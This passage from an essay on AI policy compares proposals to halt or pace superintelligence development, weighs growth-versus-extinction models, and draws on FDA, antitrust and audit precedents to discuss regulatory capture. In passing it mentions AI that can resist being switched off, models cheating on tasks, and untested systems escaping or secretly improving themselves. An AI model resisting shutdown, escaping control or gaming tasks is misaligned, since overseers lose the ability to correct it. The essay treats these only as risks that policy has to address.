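*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the strictest current proposal, a treaty drafted in 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would start with a law in one country, and they summarise their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A public statement in October 2025 asked for a prohibition on superintelligence but did not draft a law. The AI Futures Project wants to pause first and then negotiate,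 as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Altman and Brockman make the mildest proposal, a limit on capability, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

| Proposal | What stops | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, worldwide | A council led by the United States and China, with inspectors and sanctions | Years of success in alignment research and agreement that the methods work |
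| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development for a time | A new US agency | The pause ends when the agency has rules and a review process; the ban has no end |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| AI Futures plan | AI research and development | Governments, under a deal if they can reach one | A slowdown deal, or China's refusal to make one |
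| OpenAI's cap | Progress past each capability threshold | Not specified | Evidence of sufficient safeguards at that threshold |

Under the MIRI treaty, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and anyone who used more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the upper limit. People could go on using existing models. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one.

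A limit on computation alone would soon become ineffective, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After a little more than four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ today. They would therefore restrict research as well, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea.

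The Sanders–Casar bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Its reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, but the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". A regulator using the first definition could conclude that a model already on sale was illegal, and the new agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence.

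The two documents also differ on AI that can resist being switched off. The announcement includes such systems in the bill's ban, while the summary has the agency supervise the removal of that ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors announced the bill before releasing its full text and that its support in Congress was unclear.

Tens of thousands of people signed the October 2025 statement, including Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They probably could not have agreed on a law. The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus and how much public support would count as strong.

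Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a slowdown, perhaps through an agreement like MIRI's treaty. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. This is the only one of the five proposals that includes a plan for what to do if countries can't reach an agreement.

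Altman and Brockman want a limit for a different reason. They argue that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

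OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. A cap on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. A company could stay within the cap and still make its models more capable by having them reason for longer. OpenAI would use other tests too, but it has not named the first threshold, a body to check compliance or a penalty for exceeding the cap.

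### What a halt would buy

The main argument for a halt is that safety research needs more time than the race to build more capable AI allows. Developers can't reliably stop users from tricking current models into breaking their rules, or stop the models from cheating on tasks. Scher and his colleagues expect alignment to be much harder for superintelligence, because people might not survive the first serious mistake. They think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for one lasting decades. Nobody has solved alignment, so this estimate is a judgement, and researchers who expect faster progress can reasonably want a shorter halt.

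Governments could also use the time to build institutions. Even if engineers solved alignment next year, legislators would still have to deal with mass unemployment, criminals who misuse AI, and companies or states that gain too much power from it. A new agency has to hire experts and write rules before it can judge models. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until the agency was ready.

The third argument for a halt is that stopping may become harder with time. Inspectors need to watch only large training runs until someone trains a dangerous model, after which they would also have to control everyone who could run it. Chips are also spreading to more countries, governments may build secret data centres, and better algorithms let smaller groups do what now takes a large company. An opponent can answer that evidence of danger will also improve, and that leaders will find it easier to agree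 on a halt after a clear warning. Scher and his colleagues reply that such a warning might come too late.

A pause in training can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the pause lasts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay. According to UA.News, Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all.

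Waiting periods for using new models in AI research do better in Lifland's calculations, because they apply again whenever a better model arrives. He estimates that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He considers these figures highly uncertain. His organisation wants stronger measures, so it has an interest in finding weak ones inadequate.

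### China and enforcement

The most common objection to a halt is that China would take the lead. Scher and his colleagues, who want a halt themselves, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are a strong argument against a long halt by one country.

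They are a weaker argument against a short pause to start negotiations. A two-month pause would use up a third of a six-month lead and would show whether China was willing to talk. It might also encourage China to wait for further concessions, so Lifland's plan depends on the United States being willing to resume development. A long halt that included China would not give away the lead this way, if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

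The history of arms control suggests that governments could count AI chips more easily than they could police AI research. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that did not provide for inspections, and it then ran a large secret programme in laboratories that looked like civilian ones. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. AI chips are more like the missiles, because frontier training takes thousands of them, few companies can make them, and they use a lot of electricity.

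Inspectors would still have trouble telling what the chips were doing, because developers use the same chips to train new models and to run old ones. Scher and his colleagues want devices built into the chips to tell these uses apart, but engineers haven't perfected them, so inspectors would at first need constant physical access. Governments would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and his colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which limits how many people governments would have to monitor, but they would be watching individual scientists.

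None of this would stop a country that broke the treaty openly. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's AI projects. Disrupting a nuclear power's projects could be as dangerous as the AI itself. Verification could plausibly detect large, secret training runs, but enforcement is plausible only if no powerful country decides to leave the treaty.

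### Stockpiled computing power

A halt might also make later progress more sudden. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists "hardware overhang" among the things that could make AI more dangerous. An overhang is computing power that builds up while developers aren't allowed to use it for training. Suppose that the largest possible training run would normally grow fourfold each year, and that factories kept making chips during a three-year halt. When the halt ended, a developer could train a model with 64 times as much computation as before. Without the halt, researchers could have learned from the models built in the intervening years.

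Governments could avoid such a jump by raising the limit in steps, so that developers still had to build the intermediate models. They could also restrict chip production, and some companies would buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't train larger models. But demand for chips would not disappear, because people would still use existing models. The danger is greatest if the halt collapses, because nobody would then enforce the steps.

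MIRI's draft would leave some of this danger in place because it would let chips exist so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. A government that left the treaty could therefore start training quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and his colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give the others much longer to respond, but it would also take useful technology away from everyone.

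### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones worked out when the benefits of AI are worth a risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and also has a fixed chance of ending the world for each year of use. It is worth using the AI for another year if

growth in consumption > yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life

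Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, and economists' estimates of what people pay to avoid fatal risks imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about 6 times a year's consumption. In this calculation, a 1% yearly chance of extinction means an expected loss of 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so continuing AI development is worthwhile. If the yearly chance is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, and it is best to stop at once.

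At 1%, people should also stop eventually, because as they grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more. They should stop when the multiple reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being whether she is rich or poor. If γ is 2 or 3, her well-being can't rise above a certain ceiling, however much money she has.

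| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, the multiple equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, counting today's consumption as 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. When γ is 2, the multiple is 7 times consumption, minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or about 1.57 times today's level. Two people who agree about everything AI will do could therefore disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or stop after a few years, because they disagree about how much good it does to make rich people richer.

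Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and a small change in them reverses the answer. He also finds an important exception to the caution in the lower rows of the table: if AI extends life, much larger risks can be worth taking. People would then gain years of life, which is also what they risk losing, and the value of those years doesn't shrink as people get richer.

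His simple model does not allow for safety research, because the yearly risk stays the same however long people wait. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the analysis to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

### Lives lost by waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for moving fairly fast, mainly because superintelligence could extend people's lives. He compares launching it to dangerous surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million in a year of delay, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

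He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that success would give them about 1,400. If an immediate launch had a probability x of killing everyone, it would raise average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The average hides a terrible gamble, since in 97 cases out of 100 everyone would die at once. Bostrom uses this calculation only as a first step, and his later models allow for the fact that few people would bet their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. The result also depends on the size of the cure. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

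People can also launch later, after more safety work. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about one in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If the risk of launching today were 20%, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk to 18% or less. Bostrom therefore finds that delay has little value when safety research is either very slow or so fast that it soon finishes. In his first timing model, most of the best delays are shorter than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

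He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a superintelligence-capable system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait a few months or years before full deployment. Amodei similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. MIRI's researchers would instead halt development before anyone builds such a system. Bostrom's plan requires a company to keep the system under control and protect it from theft while its competitors also wait. If an untested system could escape or secretly improve itself, people might not have the safe waiting period in which Bostrom expects the fastest progress.

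In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He warns in a note to the forum version that the paper leaves out important factors, including how to minimise the risk of extinction for the sake of future generations. This choice matters greatly because a year's delay deprives many living people of their chance at a longer life but barely affects people born in later centuries, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing at all. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom had shown that very long delays could be best for future generations if they made extinction less likely.

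Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers that superintelligence might remove. McAleese cites synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, and concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the others. This strengthens Bostrom's case even for someone who cares mainly about future generations, but only if pathogens or other technologies are about as likely as AI to cause extinction.

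The models also predict that people in different circumstances will disagree. In Bostrom's, the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want AI soon, because they have less to lose by taking the risk and less time to wait. Jones finds the same for people with low incomes. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He presumably thinks the risk is too high, or safety research too useful, for Bostrom's case for speed to hold.

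These calculations weaken the claim that any risk of extinction justifies an indefinite halt. They also make it hard to argue for speed by pointing only to new drugs or economic growth. Someone who wants to launch superintelligence early to help people who are dying has to show that it would greatly extend their lives and that another year of research would not make it much safer.

### Starting again

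A temporary restriction may outlast its purpose. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban was still in force more than 50 years later, when quieter designs were available. Politicians may keep a halt in place because they fear being blamed for an accident after lifting it more than they fear complaints about inventions that nobody has seen.

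Some of the proposals would make restarting difficult. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, a separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Opponents of AI could keep the moratorium in place by blocking that law. The October 2025 statement makes strong public support a condition for restarting, and that support might never come even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

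Congress could instead make a halt expire after a year unless members voted to renew it. Supporters would then have to show that the time had produced something useful, but a company could wait out the year without improving its safety work. People can restart a technology in stages, as the Asilomar scientists did when they replaced their pause on recombinant DNA within a year. However, they were pausing experiments they wanted to do, while a government halt on AI would stop companies against their will.

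Scher and his colleagues defend a long halt by arguing that leaders could shorten it if they later became more confident. This is true only if the treaty gives someone the power and a reason to shorten it. They propose conditions for ending the halt, including a record of successful alignment research over several years. Researchers can work towards such a record more directly than towards public support, but governments would still have to agree in advance on what counts as success.

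### Who would hold the power

Critics of a halt also worry about giving governments too much control. MIRI's treaty would put the largest collections of chips under surveillance, restrict what scientists may study, and give the United States and China the most influence. MIRI admits that officials could abuse these powers, but replies that without a treaty, a private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

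In their reply, they assume that the company would succeed in aligning its superintelligence, though they think this unlikely. If it failed, nobody would control the technology, and concentrated power would be a minor worry. The comparison is still an answer to people who are confident about alignment, because they should expect somebody to gain that power. It is less persuasive to someone who expects many companies to build roughly equal systems. Limiting inspectors' powers and publishing their findings would reduce the danger of abuse, but neither would give smaller countries an equal say.

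A halt might also protect the companies that campaigners most distrust. Under MIRI's treaty, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling their current models, while a newcomer would be limited to 10²⁴ operations, a fraction of what the leaders have used. No audit or licensing fee would create as high a barrier. The leaders would still lose the growth that investors have paid for, which may be why none of them has asked for this treaty. But legislators who want a halt would have to decide how much the companies may charge for models that competitors aren't allowed to match.

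### Campaigners against the companies' plans

The companies' calls to slow down seem to be more than a scheme to hold back their rivals, since people with a different interest have asked for much more. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, and in the same month he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Lifland calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with his rejection of a pause. Amodei suggests blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, while Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

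Campaigners disagree with one another too. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a supporter of international regulation calls a global pause highly unlikely and asks governments to begin by monitoring computing power and enforcing the law. Leahy and Gabe complain about people who say in private that they want AI progress to stop but publicly support whatever seems feasible. If many people do this, a mild proposal doesn't show that its author thinks the danger is mild.

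Campaigners also gain from alarm, so their agreement with Anthropic about the danger adds little evidence. Their opinion of Anthropic's remedy can be more useful, because they wouldn't benefit from a weak rule that protected the company's profits. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and considers the waiting period helpful but too short.

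If a legislator suspects that a waiting period would help Anthropic against its rivals, that is a reason to examine the waiting period but not to reject MIRI's treaty, which would stop Anthropic from training its next model.

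## How should rules be written when those who ask for them stand to gain?

A legislator can examine a waiting period without first finding out why Anthropic wants one. Governments often treat interested speakers this way. They need what companies know, so they listen to them but limit how much depends on the companies' honesty.

### Institutions that listen without trusting

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to show in well-controlled trials that the drug works. The company designs the trials, pays for them and hopes they succeed. But it has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan before a trial starts and the detailed data afterwards. The agency's statisticians redo the analysis and its inspectors visit some of the trial sites, so the FDA doesn't need to know whether the company sincerely believes in the drug.

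The FDA's access to unpublished trials makes it much harder for a company to show the agency only the evidence it likes. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials to be positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look successful. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% to be positive.

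The FDA has been slower to act once a drug is on sale. In a 2000 trial, patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older drug. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and the FDA did not add a warning to the label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial pointed to the same danger. The agency also depends on the industry's money, since companies' fees now cover more than half the cost of its drug reviews.

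The FDA asks outside experts for advice too, and many of them have worked for drug companies. Federal law bars advisers from decisions that affect their own finances, whatever their motives, unless the agency needs their expertise enough to grant a waiver. In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 advisers about Vioxx and a similar drug, Bextra. They voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return to the market and 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale. Ten of the advisers had ties to companies that made such drugs, and those ten voted 9 to 1 in favour each time. Without their votes, the panel would have opposed both drugs. That seems to have been unusual, because a review of 221 earlier FDA meetings found none where excluding members with conflicts would have reversed the outcome.

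American antitrust law almost entirely ignores lobbyists' motives. In the 1950s a group of railways paid for a publicity campaign against trucking companies, partly through front organisations, and the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid people to ask for a law, even if they only want to ruin their competitors. It reasoned that the government would lose valuable information if people could not speak on matters in which they had a financial stake. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying of officials, so lawyers call it the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

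The doctrine doesn't protect shams, in which someone uses petitioning itself to hurt a rival and doesn't care about the outcome. The Court ruled in 1993 that judges must first ask whether a lawsuit is objectively baseless, and may consider motive only if it is. This leaves room for abuse. The maker of a branded drug can petition the FDA with a warning that a cheaper copy would be unsafe, and the agency may take months to answer. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA denied 92% of such petitions between 2011 and 2015. A company can still profit from a denied petition if it earns more from the extra months without competition than it spent on lawyers.

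The protection is also narrower when companies write the rule themselves. Many American states and cities adopt an electrical code that a private association publishes. In 1980, before the association voted on whether to allow plastic conduit for electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying. The steel companies could tell a legislature that plastic was dangerous, but the protection did not cover filling the association's meeting with people recruited to vote their way.

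### Six questions for a proposed rule

These institutions work, when they do, without anyone discovering a company's motive. Their failures suggest what a legislator should ask about a rule instead:

1. **Who bears the cost?** A company is unlikely to be using a rule against its rivals if the rule costs it more than it costs them.
2. **Who is exempt?** An exemption for small firms helps less if they lose it just as they begin to compete with the leaders.
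3. **Who writes the standard?** The details of a test or threshold can matter more than the law that requires it, and fewer people watch them.
4. **Who pays the inspector?** It also matters who chooses him and who can dismiss him.
5. **What liability remains?** A company may want a rule because obeying it would protect the company from lawsuits.
6. **How does the rule end?** Someone needs the power to lift a rule that has stopped being useful, and a reason to do it.

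The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a partly similar list. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would avoid rules that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few firms. They also want rules that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Such a rule would be worth having even if the people who proposed it were lying.

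Good experimental evidence shows that how inspectors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists checked the auditors' work in an experiment on 473 plants, published in 2013. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants then polluted less.

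### Exemptions, liability and state law in Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers five principles as an early outline of a federal law. HotAir and UA.News summarise them as follows.

| Principle | What companies would have to do | Who would check or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | Evaluators or regulators, who could see sensitive material that the public could not |
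| Testing and auditing | Submit models to tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks | A public agency or testers it licenses; the government could block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Government staff or licensed private organisations |
| Waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work | An agency, which could make the wait much longer |
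| Pacing | Meet safety and security requirements that depend on how capable the model is | An agency, which would set the thresholds and block models that fall short |

Amodei writes that the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". HotAir published the objection that Anthropic's October draft bill defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the number now used to train the leading models. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and so does the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

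The lower threshold would not cover start-ups if Congress also kept the revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's June framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Computing power alone is a poor guide, because at the rate of improvement that MIRI's researchers cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, much as financial regulators do with banks. But these rules would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

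Amodei asks for less protection from liability than we would expect from a company trying to protect itself. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that regulation should not weaken the existing right to sue and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". This answers Erickson's complaint that the September essay did not mention liability. But Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care, and a victim would find that failure hard to show when the evidence is inside the company. A strict rule, under which a company pays however careful it was, would probably cost Anthropic more.

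Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would rely on lawsuits rather than a new regulator. In Townhall's *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026), he argues that companies should pay for the harm they do instead of trying to satisfy a panel of supposed experts. But he thinks the attack on Hugging Face would not have supported a claim, because it caused no actual damages. Lawsuits alone would therefore have been a weak response to the clearest warning of the year. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei is right that liability isn't enough, but Glock's objection to expert panels is a good reason to keep it.

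Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states may go further in most areas. This departs from Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden some state laws. The FRONTIER Act has changed in the same direction, and more protective state laws would survive under a summary published on 19 November by one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". I think the federal AI agency should not, because strong state laws are partly a safeguard in case that agency grows too close to the industry.

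Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group of technology companies, warns that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small firms. His members would gain from a single standard, but legislators can check his claim by asking which rules conflict. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a federal proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

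### The five principles one at a time

Risk assessment costs a large company little, so the main question is who decides what the assessment must contain. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. If a company can give the government one document and run itself by another, a legal requirement to assess risk may produce only paperwork. Congress could borrow the FDA's solution and require companies to submit their internal assessments and the underlying test results, including those they would rather leave out.

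Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model for **testing and auditing**. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying new designs, which shows both the value and the danger of relying on a manufacturer's expertise. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a U.S. House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency.

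Amodei's essay would have the government license private testers. CNA reports that the October draft asked evaluators only to register with the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks that without licences auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Licences would help, but Gujarat's auditors also needed official accreditation and still passed most of the factories that broke the rules. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's Anthony Cimino has said the company is considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". A law could prevent it by having the agency assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies.

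Bank supervision is a precedent for embedded evaluators, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the limits of this approach. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they found. Evaluators inside Anthropic might likewise report a danger that nobody removes. The law could require the agency to answer each serious finding by a deadline and publish its answer. The law should also list the records evaluators may see because, according to thezvi, companies have been reluctant to give full employee-like access where it would expose their intellectual property.

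The effect of the waiting period depends on what "significantly more capable" means. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model and OpenAI finishes an equally good one 60 days later. If the phrase means better than every other company's model, only Anthropic has to wait, and its lead in using AI for research is gone when the 60 days end. If it means better than the company's own previous model, both have to wait and Anthropic keeps its lead. The second definition is safer, because under the first OpenAI could immediately use an equally powerful model to build its successor, which is the danger the wait is meant to reduce. But the second also favors whichever company is ahead, so a legislator who suspects Anthropic of protecting its position might choose the first.

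Someone other than the companies would have to define the exception for safety work, since each could describe useful research as safety research. Since the agency can lengthen the wait, it should also have to shorten it if evaluators are learning little. Congress could require this and have the agency publish, say once a year, what evaluators had learned during the waits.

Amodei prefers to pace AI development by blocking models rather than limiting computing power, but this makes the rules easier to capture. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but they have to judge whether a model is too capable and whether its safeguards are good enough, and companies can influence a judgement more easily than a count. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone knows how to judge a model's future dangers reliably. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,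 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Limiting computing power would avoid some of this, though it could also lock in the companies' current ranking.

The security requirements could favour Anthropic too. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers, and Amodei hopes its experience will help lawmakers see how pacing might work. If the agency wrote that method into its rules, competitors who protected their models in another way would have to rebuild their systems. The agency could instead require a result, such as a team of government hackers failing to steal the weights, and let each company decide how to achieve it.

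Amodei has promised to make passing these principles one of his top priorities. Bullock doesn't believe him, because the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted did not do what the essay describes. He suggests writing the strong bill and publicly asking whether Anthropic supports it. The answer would be useful evidence about the company, but Congress could pass the bill either way.

### An industry body or a public agency

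Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different inspector on 14 July. It would be a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. According to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, companies would at first share models with the body up to 30 days before release. Later, a model might have to pass the body's assessment before it could be sold in the United States. Models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

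Hassabis expects the body's funding to "mostly come from industry". The body would develop its tests in consultation with the companies and only "eventually" build secret tests of its own. It would also decide which models count as frontier models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but no company executives. Tech Trenches still argues that the companies would have too much influence by funding the body and helping to develop its tests, even if everyone involved were honest.

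FINRA's record gives some support to that worry. In 2024, regulatory fees from member firms made up $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion in operating revenue. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, read all its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. That period included the financial crisis and its aftermath, so the low number may not mean that bankers behaved well.

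Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its work. An AI body modeled on FINRA would be weaker than FINRA if it lacked such a law or agency behind it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and protect competition and personal data.

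The industry body Hassabis proposes could start sooner than a federal agency and pay salaries closer to those at the companies. A public agency can also depend on money from the firms it regulates. Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a lender could come under its supervision by changing its charter. Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, did so in 2007, not long before its losses forced it to sell itself. Congress later abolished the office. Industry money is less dangerous if the law fixes the amount and companies can't withhold it or take it to a friendlier regulator. With funding set up this way, and with secret tests from the first day as Tech Trenches proposes, Hassabis's body could do technical work for a public agency that kept the power to block models.

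### Regulators have interests too

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a little unfair, because Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process, and in June he asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Still, a president who disliked a company could threaten to block its models, and in February the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. Ordinary officials may instead be too cautious, because they fear being blamed for an accident.

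Anthropic's draft dealt with this by requiring a judge's order for any suspension. Bullock concedes that this might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch. But thezvi argues that officials should stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because it could do irreversible damage during the legal dispute.

Congress could let the agency block a model immediately but make the block lapse unless a court extended it. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, and these normally expire within 14 days. If the agency also had to publish its reasons, an official who acted out of spite would cost a company two weeks of sales and would have to defend himself in court. These rules would not stop a determined president, but he would have less power than one who can delay a model indefinitely by private pressure.

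### When fear of capture blocks every rule

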